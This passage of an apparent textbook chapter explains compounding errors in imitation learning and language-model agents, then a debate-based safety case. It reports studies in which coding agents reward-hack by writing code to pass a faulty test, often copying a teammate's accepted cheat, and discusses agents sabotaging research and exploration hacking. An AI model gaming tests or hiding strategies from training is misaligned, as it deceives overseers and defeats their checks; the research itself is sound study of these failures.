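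Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out when guaranteeing long-run coverage on every sequence must make a forecaster's sets worse on i.i.d. data. They require the average miss rate over T rounds to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every sequence, so a larger β is a stricter requirement. On i.i.d. data, they count the rounds in which the true answer is in either the forecaster's set or the ideal set but not both. For β up to 1/2, the smallest achievable count grows as √T, the same rate as with no long-run requirement, because the forecaster still has to learn the distribution. For β above 1/2, it grows as T^β, because the requirement then allows less variation in the number of misses than would occur by chance. Their algorithm achieves these rates by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the next result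 could break the long-run limit.

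## A steering controller whose mistakes change what it sees next

Developers often train a controller for a car or a robot to copy an expert, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. For a car, they record what a good driver saw and did, and train a model to predict the driver's action from each camera image. They can measure the model's error rate ε on held-back images from the expert's drives, where ε is the share of images for which the model picks a different action from the expert.

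Once the model drives, its own steering determines the next image. After it drifts to one side, no training example shows how to steer back. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that this breaks the i.i.d. assumption and shows that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, still notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the robot acts on its own.

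### How one mistake can spoil a whole run

Suppose a run has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road. The model and the expert see the same images until they first disagree. On the expert's images the model disagrees Tε times per run on average, so the chance of at least one disagreement is at most Tε. After that, anything may happen, but the run can't cost more than T. Therefore

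extra cost ≤ Tε · T = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10. A model that agrees with the expert on 99.9% of images may still spend an average of 10 steps in every 100 off the road.

Some controllers do perform this badly. Suppose the expert never leaves the road, and the model errs only on the first step, where it turns the wrong way in 10% of runs. Averaged over 100 steps, its error rate is 0.1%. The wrong turn takes the car onto the grass, which no training image shows, and the model happens to keep going straight. The car is then off the road for all 100 steps in 10% of runs, an average of 10 steps per run. If the same 0.1% error rate is spread evenly over the run, the average is about 4.9 steps, because the car spends fewer steps off the road after a later mistake. With errors still spread evenly at that rate, doubling the run to 200 steps raises the average to about 18.8,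 nearly four times as much.

### Accuracy on the controller's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a better bound for a controller whose error rate is ε on the states that it visits itself. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a run in which the controller drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Raising t by 1 hands one more step to the controller. This changes the cost only if the controller picks a different action at that step, and then by at most u. Going from t = 0 to t = T takes T such changes, so

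extra cost ≤ uTε.

With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, this is 0.1, one hundredth of the first bound. But u depends on the road. It is 1 if an expert can steer off the grass at once. If the wrong turn sends the car into a ravine, nobody can recover, so u is about 100 and the bound is 10 again.

The two bounds use different error rates. The model in the example has an error rate of 0.1% on the expert's states but 10% on the states it reaches itself, because in a tenth of its runs it is wrong at every step. With u = 1, the second bound gives 1 × 100 × 10% = 10, which equals the model's average number of mistakes per run. To bring that average down to 0.1, the controller has to be accurate on the grass as well.

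A tester who has only recordings can measure only the first error rate. If the model agrees with the expert on 3,000 independently drawn images, the zero-failure bound limits ε to 0.1% and the extra cost to 10. Lowering the limit on the extra cost to 0.1 would take about 300,000 images. If it is safe to let the controller drive in a test, the tester can count whole runs instead. With independently drawn starting conditions, 3,000 clean runs limit the chance of a bad run to 0.1%, no matter how mistakes build up within a run.

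### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), gets the expert's advice in the places where the controller ends up:

1. Start with an empty data set.
2. Choose any first controller.
3. In round i, set up a mixed driver that follows the expert with probability βᵢ at each step and the current controller otherwise.
4. Let the mixed driver complete one or more runs of T steps.
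5. Label every state it visited with the action the expert would have taken there.
6. Add these examples to the data set, keeping those from earlier rounds.
7. Train the next controller on the whole data set, and return to step 3.
8. After N rounds, keep the controller that performs best in validation.

In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so the first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. From the second round on, the controller drives and the expert only supplies labels. In the example, some of those runs end up on the grass. The expert labels each image from the grass "steer back", and the next controller trains on them.

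### From regret to the controller's own states

The states in each round depend on a controller that depends on all the earlier rounds, so the data are far from i.i.d. Ross and colleagues use no-regret learning to avoid modeling this dependence. They treat each round as one step of an online problem, in which the learner commits to a controller, then receives a batch of states, and the loss is the controller's error on that batch. A regret bound holds for any sequence of batches, including one that the learner's own controllers produce.

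Suppose the controller drives in every round, so each batch comes from its own driving. Let γ be the average regret after N rounds, and let ε_N be the average error of the best single controller in hindsight, measured on all the batches. By the definition of regret,

average error of the N controllers, each on its own states ≤ ε_N + γ.

The smallest of N numbers can't exceed their average, so at least one of the controllers has an error of at most ε_N + γ on the states it visits itself. A controller picked at random from the N has at most this error on average. By the second bound, the extra cost is at most uT(ε_N + γ). If ε_N and γ are both 0.001, this limit is 0.2 for T = 100 and u = 1.

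Training on all the data so far means choosing the controller that would have done best up to now, a strategy called "follow the leader". An adversary can defeat it when the loss scores each prediction as either right or wrong, as Cover showed for every deterministic forecaster. Ross and colleagues therefore assume a strongly convex loss, such as the squared steering error plus a penalty on large coefficients. With such a loss, γ shrinks roughly as 1/N, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

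Ordinary regret ignores the effect of early choices on later inputs, which is why it failed for the coding agent that damaged its own files. Here u accounts for those effects within a run, and each run starts from scratch, so damage doesn't carry over to the next round. But the guarantee is weak if one mistake can ruin a run, because u is then close to T, or if no controller in the class can handle both the road and the grass, because ε_N is then large.

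The argument so far assumes unlimited runs in each round. With m runs per round and losses between 0 and 1, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality adds a term of √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)) to the error. Reducing that term to 0.001 with 95% confidence would take about six million runs in total. The experiments needed far fewer, so the theorem is not a good way to estimate how much data the method requires.

### A racing game and Super Mario

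The first experiment used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. When the kart falls off, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. The controller used a linear formula to compute the steering five times a second from the colours of a 25 × 19 pixel image. A human supplied the correct joystick position for each image. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

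Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among the controllers from different rounds, the kart still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and the controller chose which of four buttons to press. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 examples. The score was the average distance Mario covered in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its examples never included getting free. DAgger scored 2,980 when the expert controlled Mario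 only in the first round. It scored slightly higher, 3,030, when the expert's share of control halved each round, possibly because the early data then contained fewer near-identical images of Mario stuck in one place.

The benefit was smaller in a third test, on handwritten words, where a program read each letter using its own guess at the previous one. Accuracy was 83.6% when the program had trained with correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, so mistakes had less chance to build up.

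### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can often scale better to long tasks than these results had long seemed to show. The T²ε bound remains correct for a controller with error rate ε, but they studied how many expert runs it takes to get a good controller, which the older analysis overestimated.

Suppose q is the chance that the controller and the expert disagree at least once in a run. The two behave identically until their first disagreement, so q is the same whichever is driving. An estimate of q from the expert's runs therefore applies to the controller's runs, and the controller's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most q times the largest possible cost of a run.

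Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the learner chooses among K fixed controllers, one of which is identical to the expert. It picks one that matches every action in n recorded runs. The zero-failure bound, widened to allow for all K candidates, then gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

q ≤ ln(K/δ) / n.

For a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 16,800 runs limit q to 0.1%. The extra loss is then at most 0.1 for 100 steps and 1 for 1,000 steps, so the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². If a run counts only as a success or a failure, the bound doesn't depend on the number of steps.

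A neural network seldom matches every recorded action, and if training only keeps the number of mistakes low, the extra factor of T can return. Foster and colleagues avoid this with the logarithmic loss, which is −ln(p) when the model gives the expert's action probability p. Summed over a run, the loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model would choose all of the run's actions. Minimising it therefore fits the model to whole runs, and small imperfections in training don't get multiplied by T.

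This result requires that some controller in the class can copy the expert, and that the controller uses the same rule, or at least the same parameters, at every step. If each step has a separate rule, ln K and the number of runs needed both grow in proportion to T, and methods like DAgger can help. Foster and colleagues prove that when the steps share a rule, no interactive method can improve on their bound for every class of controllers, although they construct special cases where interaction helps greatly.

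They tested runs of 50 to 500 steps. The gap between the copy and the expert did not grow with the length of the run for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute that growth to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert. Every copy had the same network architecture as its expert, so an exact copy was possible in principle.

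### Experts that the learner can't copy

In practice the learner often can't copy the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose sensors don't detect everything a human driver perceives. The planner in the Mario experiment also had access to information that the learner lacked.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested learners that could not match their expert on runs of 50 to 450 steps. Behaviour cloning's performance declined markedly as the runs got longer, and DAgger's declined less. Foster and colleagues had found that length had little effect in similar tasks when the learner could match its expert. The comparison suggests that the learner's inability to match its expert is the main cause of the decline, and that more recordings alone would not prevent it.

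Noise in the expert's behaviour also increases the number of runs a learner needs. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who slips at random in a fraction η of steps, and a learner that has to do as well as the expert would without slips. If the learner has only recordings of runs of T steps, the number it needs grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−T). Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 170 if η is 5% and about five billion if η is 20%. If the learner can query the same unreliable expert in the states it reaches itself, the number grows at most with the square of T.

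### Steering angles and exponential growth

Foster and colleagues' argument requires exact agreement with the expert, which is possible when the actions are button presses. A steering angle can take any value, and a trained model will almost never produce exactly the expert's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe a simple case in which a learner with n error-free examples gets within about 1/n of the right value but is exactly right with probability zero. Both ε and q are then 100%, and neither the T²ε bound nor the newer one gives a useful limit. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact agreement possible again but introduces small errors.

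They prove that such small errors can grow exponentially. Their example involves two possible systems, each with its own expert. Let x be the deviation to one side, and suppose the controller responds to it with a correction of a·x. For one choice of their parameters, the next deviation is

(1.4 + a)·x in the first system and (a − 0.9)·x in the second.

The first expert uses a = −1.4 and the second a = 0.9, so each removes any deviation in one step. In the other expert's system, either response multiplies the size of the deviation by 2.3 at every step. The recordings contain no sideways deviations, so they look the same in both systems and give no evidence about which response is right. The best compromise, a = −0.25, multiplies the size of the deviation by 1.15 per step in either system, which compounds to a factor of more than a million over 100 steps. Both systems would settle if the controller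 did nothing, but then it would not match the recorded actions.

The full theorem covers smooth controllers that react only to the current state and whose added randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For some well-behaved systems, their error in use over T steps is at least of order 1.05^T times the error a good learner can achieve on the expert's data, until the error in use reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the system is unstable without control, the factor can be 2^T, and no method that uses only the expert's recordings can avoid it.

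Quick recovery by the expert is therefore not enough. In this example the expert corrects every deviation immediately, as with a small u, but the learner's training data contains no such corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's own runs vary enough to cover the states around the usual path.

### Chunks of actions and noisy demonstrations

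Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In the first, action chunking, the controller chooses several actions from one observation and carries them all out before observing again. If the system is stable without feedback, earlier deviations fade during a chunk because the controller isn't reacting to them. They prove that with long enough chunks, the squared error in use is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the run. This is consistent with the 1.05^T theorem, because a chunking controller doesn't react to the current state at every step.

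Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller keeps moving the arm to whatever position the model outputs. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate, but predicting several actions and carrying out only the first did not. In a simulated running task without such a controller, chunking performed very badly.

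Stability may be only part of the explanation. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with a controller that chooses one action at a time from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the delayed controller did as well as chunking or better. They agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but find that acting on old observations is often enough to do the same. The human demonstrators' actions were also easier to predict from an observation ten steps old than from the current one.

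The second remedy changes the data, so it also works for some systems that are unstable without control. While the expert drives, the developer adds small random disturbances to the actions the car carries out, but records the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small deviations. Zhang and colleagues train on an equal mix of disturbed and undisturbed runs, and prove that the squared error in use is at most proportional to T times the error on that mix. The proof requires a smooth system and an expert who can bring it back from small deviations. The 2^T theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes the learner sees only undisturbed runs.

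In a simulated running task, this method did about as well as DAgger, even though the developer collected all the data before training. It failed badly when the disturbed actions were recorded instead of the intended ones. The expert also stays in control throughout data collection, whereas DAgger lets a half-trained controller drive. However, the disturbances only produce examples near the expert's path. A controller that ends up far from that path, like Mario pressed against an obstacle, would still have no example to follow.

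## Language-model agents that read their own and each other's outputs

A language-model agent works through a task in many steps, and whatever it writes at one step becomes part of its input for the next. Like the car on the grass, it can end up facing inputs that no test contained. The simplest prediction of its reliability ignores this. If each step is right with probability p, whatever happened before, then the chance that t steps are all right is

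p^t.

This chance falls below one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. They then test whether accuracy per step stays constant.

### Planting mistakes in a running sum

The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

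Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn against the total that the model had reported one turn earlier, so that an old mistake did not count twice. Accuracy still fell as the run went on. Either the growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop from turn 1 with an error-free history is due to length, and any further drop as the share of planted errors rises is due to the errors.

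Both effects occurred. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, so size largely removed the effect of length. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

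But self-conditioning can't explain why so many runs went wrong within 15 turns. The first mistake in a run always follows a flawless history, so the chance of a run without mistakes doesn't depend on how the model reacts to mistakes. Self-conditioning affects how much goes wrong after the first mistake. Testing single steps with correct histories doesn't measure this, which is why the T²ε bound for the steering controller assumes the worst after the first disagreement.

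Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get tasks right rather than just continue a text, and that their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

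Removing the mistakes from the model's input can also help. Accuracy improved when the input included only the model's most recent turns, although this works only for tasks that don't need older ones. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a software command right after it fails. Telling them not to repeat it did not help, but replacing the exact text of the failed command with a description of the failure stopped all exact repeats.

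### Lookup, local processing and counting

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used a 400-step task to score separately three of the skills involved in adding a number to a running total. At each step, the model receives a record with a code and two numbers. It must write how many records it has received, then either copy the code and add the two numbers or, if the code has appeared before, report a duplicate. Serval ran Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, 20 times on each of two machines.

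On the first machine, the chance of a first mistake in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The rates for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49%, and the counter was right at all 8,000 steps. Among duplicates of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards, so it did not get worse at the same lookup. But the later steps also contained duplicates from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which it missed more often. It also mistook 39 new codes for old ones after step 200, compared with one before. Accuracy per step fell because the later steps were harder, so a test of the first 200 steps would have overestimated accuracy on the rest.

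The model's counter was perfect but easily disrupted. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines, while any effect on copying and adding was much smaller. In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's earlier answers so that its counter was 10 too high. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs and never corrected it. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, this would be one mistake, because the model kept adding 1 correctly, but a user would find every later line wrong. When Serval added a reminder of the true count before each message, the counter recovered within two steps in every run. Serval knew the right count, whereas an agent in use would need a reliable source for it.

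### Errors in both directions on realistic tasks

For agents doing practical work, p^t can overestimate or underestimate their success rate. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a Qwen3 model completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed 22%. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which chained 20 segments of work together, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments on their own. That predicts a 35% pass rate for the chain, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Part of that gap arose because the chain's grading did not recheck every intermediate result.

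Clustered mistakes can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent makes one mistake per 100 steps on average. If the mistakes are independent, 37% of 100-step runs have no mistakes. If they come in bunches of five, there is one bunch per 500 steps on average, and about 82% of runs have no mistakes, even though the average accuracy is the same.

Mistakes seem to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks produce more failed edits, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failure itself the way planting mistakes in an agent's work does.

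### Agents that see a teammate cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's output, so one agent's mistake can become another's input. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this using programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

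Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Before each experiment, he recorded the design, the sample size, the main outcome and the planned analysis, so that he could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Most of the agents used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents whose record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work. Some problems may tempt agents more than others, which would produce cheats both in the record and afterwards. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record himself:

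| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% for gpt-5.6-luna is far above the 7% for agents working alone, even though nobody had cheated yet. Most of the difference probably comes from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A tester could have found this part of the effect with single agents, but only by using the team's exact instructions.

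In one experiment, some agents copied cheats that an AI reviewer had rejected. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. The record still contained a method for passing the faulty test, which no honest solution could pass.

To see how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without acceptance labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating on the first of two problems rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds where they posted warnings. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the problem. If the 2% includes agents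 working on the second problem, the gap between 2% and 44% is partly due to the difference between the problems.

### Why tests of single agents miss this

When an agent is tested alone, its inputs never include a teammate's accepted cheat. No reweighting of those test results could have produced the 94%, just as none could have accounted for the scanner missing from the hospital's test.

A tester could plant a cheat in a single agent's input and measure how often the agent copies it. But a small difference in that rate can decide whether cheating spreads or dies out. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, analyse a chain in which each agent consults k accepted programs from the agent before it. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of the k is a cheat, and u the chance that it solves the task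 honestly when none is. While cheats are rare, each link multiplies their share of the accepted programs by

R = kθ/u.

Suppose k is 5 and u is 50%. If θ is 8%, R is 0.8, and a share of 1% shrinks to about 0.1% over ten links. If θ is 12%, R is 1.2, and the same 1% share grows to about 6%. A tester with 100 trials could hardly distinguish 8% from 12%.

Groups can also behave differently when their members seem alike individually. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used the measured behaviour of four language models to simulate groups of 24 agents, which interacted in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. Individually, the four models had almost the same tendency to choose "her" or "his", but groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two settled on "his". For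 another pair of words, groups of six or more reversed their members' individual preference, which a test on pairs would have missed.

### Whole runs and whole groups as observations

A valid test lets the agent or group work as it will in use. The tester draws tasks at random, runs each one from start to finish, and records whether the run contained a failure. As with the steering controller, the zero-failure bound limits the chance of a run with a failure, because only the runs have to be independent of each other.

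This leaves far fewer observations. A hundred clean runs of 400 steps contain 40,000 correct steps, but they put an upper limit of only 3% on the chance of a bad run. Twelve clean networks of 256 agents put an upper limit of 22% on the chance of a bad network, whereas treating their 3,072 agents as independent would suggest a failure rate below 0.1%. Lowering the limit for networks to 1% would take 299 clean networks, or about 76,500 agents.

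If the tester wants the average failure rate per agent, each group is worth more than one observation but less than its full size. Suppose the results of any two agents in a group of m have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent agents, so for N agents in total

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) measured such correlations in groups of eight copies of one model. After 30 rounds of discussing a budget, the agents' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of copies that had not interacted. Agents that spent the same effort writing alone showed about three quarters of this extra shift, so long histories caused much of it. The correlation within groups reached 0.129,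 which inflated the variance by a factor of up to 1.91, so eight agents gave as much information as about four independent ones. If the same correlation held in a network of 256 agents, the network would give less information than eight independent agents.

Zheng and colleagues recommend treating each interacting group as one observation. This is awkward if all of a company's agents share one memory or code repository, because the company then has only one group and a tester would need many separate copies of the whole system. The copies must also match the real system in group size and instructions, since a single sentence greatly changed the cheating rate in Vaid's experiments.

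### Which effects newer models have lost

Training models to reason before they answer removed self-conditioning in the running sum, but it did not stop agents from copying cheats they had seen. The gpt-5.6-luna agents reasoned before acting, and many justified cheating by pointing out that an earlier cheat had been accepted. When it could see one accepted cheat, the model cheated more often than the older gpt-4.1.

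Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, and earlier ones did copy cheats in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 52% to 85% of first attempts, depending on how many examples it saw, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% to 17%.

However, first attempts alone can understate how often a model cheats. GPT-5.5 copied less than 1% of the time on its first attempt. When that attempt failed and it could revise its code using the error messages, it cheated in about 15% of cases if it had seen three examples and 25% if it had seen ten.

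## A safety case that relies on continued training

A test before release covers only the system and inputs the tester had at the time. A developer can instead keep training the system throughout its use, on the decisions it faces, so that it adapts when the inputs change. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out when this would be enough in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do serious harm and so only average behaviour over time matters.

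The UK AI Security Institute has since used the argument in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on continued training to keep an AI research agent honest after its release.

### The low-stakes bound

Christiano's bound depends on two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can cost, including its later consequences, if the system behaves well from then on. The other is the retraining delay k, counted in decisions. By the time the system makes decision t + k, the developer has trained it on everything up to decision t. Christiano compares the system with an aligned one, which does what its developers intend. The total loss over T decisions should exceed the aligned system's by no more than the order of

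ρk√T.

Ignoring constants, the bound on the extra loss is 100,000 for ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, or 0.1 per decision. With k = 1, the bound is 1,000, or 0.001 per decision. Since the extra loss can't exceed ρT anyway, the bound is informative only if T is larger than k², which is 10,000 decisions for k = 100.

ρ is nearly the same quantity as the steering controller's u, which is the largest loss one mistake could cause if the expert took over immediately afterwards. For the coding agent that ruined its files on the first task, ρ is about as large as the number of remaining tasks, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

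A setting counts as low-stakes only if AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people. Christiano doesn't regard such a world as safe. Even if safeguards forced every big change to happen in thousands of small steps, the situation could deteriorate through steps that people didn't understand. He chose the setting because the main problem it leaves is finding a good objective to train on.

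### From single decisions to the total

Suppose a system makes three decisions, and an aligned system would achieve a total value of 100. After the first decision, the best an aligned successor could still achieve is 98. The second decision does no damage, and the third reduces that best achievable value to 93. The total loss of 7 is the sum of the losses from the three decisions, 2 + 0 + 5.

The losses can be added in the same way for any number of decisions. Each loss measures what would have happened if an aligned system had taken over immediately afterwards, so the developer doesn't have to model how one mistake leads to the next. The developer then needs a training method whose total loss on these decisions is only slightly higher than the aligned system's on the same inputs. This guarantee is called a regret bound, and it holds however the inputs arise.

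Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes the parameters a little after each example in the direction that reduces the loss. Let w be the current parameters, w* the aligned model's parameters, g the gradient of the latest loss and η the step size. One step changes the squared distance to w* as follows:

|new w − w*|² = |w − w*|² − 2η g·(w − w*) + η²|g|².

If the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, then g·(w − w*) is at least the current model's extra loss. A costly decision therefore moves the parameters towards w*, apart from the small last term. This can't go on for long, because the parameters started at some finite distance D from w*. Adding up all T steps gives

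total extra loss ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where G is the size of the largest gradient. The best choice of η makes the right-hand side DG√T.

For convex losses, Christiano's allowance for the delay is larger than necessary. A developer could train k separate learners that take turns, so that each gets its feedback before its next decision. Each learner makes T/k decisions and has an extra loss of order ρ√(T/k), so their total extra loss is at most of order ρ√(kT). With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a million decisions, this bound is about 10,000 instead of 100,000.

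The losses of neural networks are not convex, so a step that reduces the latest loss may take the parameters further from w*, and the proof fails. Christiano still expects a similar bound. If gradient descent can't find the best parameters, this limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so he would compare the system with the best model that training can find. He also argues that any satisfactory alignment method must explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that this explanation would provide most of what is needed for a regret bound. The experiments he knew of in 2021 broadly agreed with the theory, though he said that contrary evidence could change his mind. These reasons make a bound plausible, but a developer can't use them to calculate the loss to expect from a particular network.

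The argument also assumes that the developer can score every decision correctly. Sometimes the right decision depends on facts that emerge years later, so Christiano settles for matching an aligned system in expectation. Debate is meant to provide a good way to score decisions.

### How the debate safety case uses the bound

Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

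People may be unable to judge such work directly. In debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when the opponent is equally capable. A model that imitates human judges makes most of the decisions. The safety case has four key claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
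2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During use, continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

For the third claim, the company keeps holding debates about the agent's actions while the agent is in use, and evaluates every action. The developers retrain the agent every k steps with the same reward as before. If the research questions change, or the agent starts to behave differently after release, this training pushes it back towards correct answers. The developers still have to show that the updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model.

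Since debate itself makes errors, Buhl and colleagues add a term to Christiano's bound:

ρk√T + ρε′T.

With ρ = 1, k = 1, T = 1,000,000 and ε′ = 1%, the two terms are 1,000 and 10,000. With longer use, the first term becomes negligible per decision, but the second stays at 0.01. Faster retraining can't reduce the second term, because the agent is learning from wrong verdicts.

The fourth claim assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. The developers must then show that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and that the agent won't take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 10. The agent makes one error per run on average, and if errors were independent, the chance of ten in one run would be about one in ten million. But an agent that wanted to sabotage research could make no errors in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth,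 with the same average error rate. The claim therefore requires a limit on errors within each run, not just on the long-run average.

The company would also train a checker to examine each finished paper and would use the paper only if it passed n debates. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing five would be one in 100,000. But an argument that exploits a fixed weakness of the judge could pass all five as easily as one.

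Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't make the whole argument strong. One large gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The debaters would then stop improving before they reached their best strategies, and the first claim would be false.

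When the stakes are high, the fourth claim fails by definition, because a few errors are enough for disaster. The third also fails, because retraining after a disaster is too late, so developers would need some other protection against models that behave well only in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest training on the agent's proposed actions before it carries any of them out, which might repair the third claim but only part of the fourth. They still consider the low-stakes case useful, since early systems under careful restrictions might do safety research that helps with later, more dangerous ones.

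### A good model to compare with, and time to correct mistakes

Low regret is useful only if the comparison class contains a model that is good enough on the inputs that occur. Christiano accepts this, and he would test beforehand whether a system can learn certain concrete tasks. He would then argue that a system able to do something impactful could also learn the tasks needed to do it safely. This last claim is an assumption about what networks can learn, which regret bounds do not establish.

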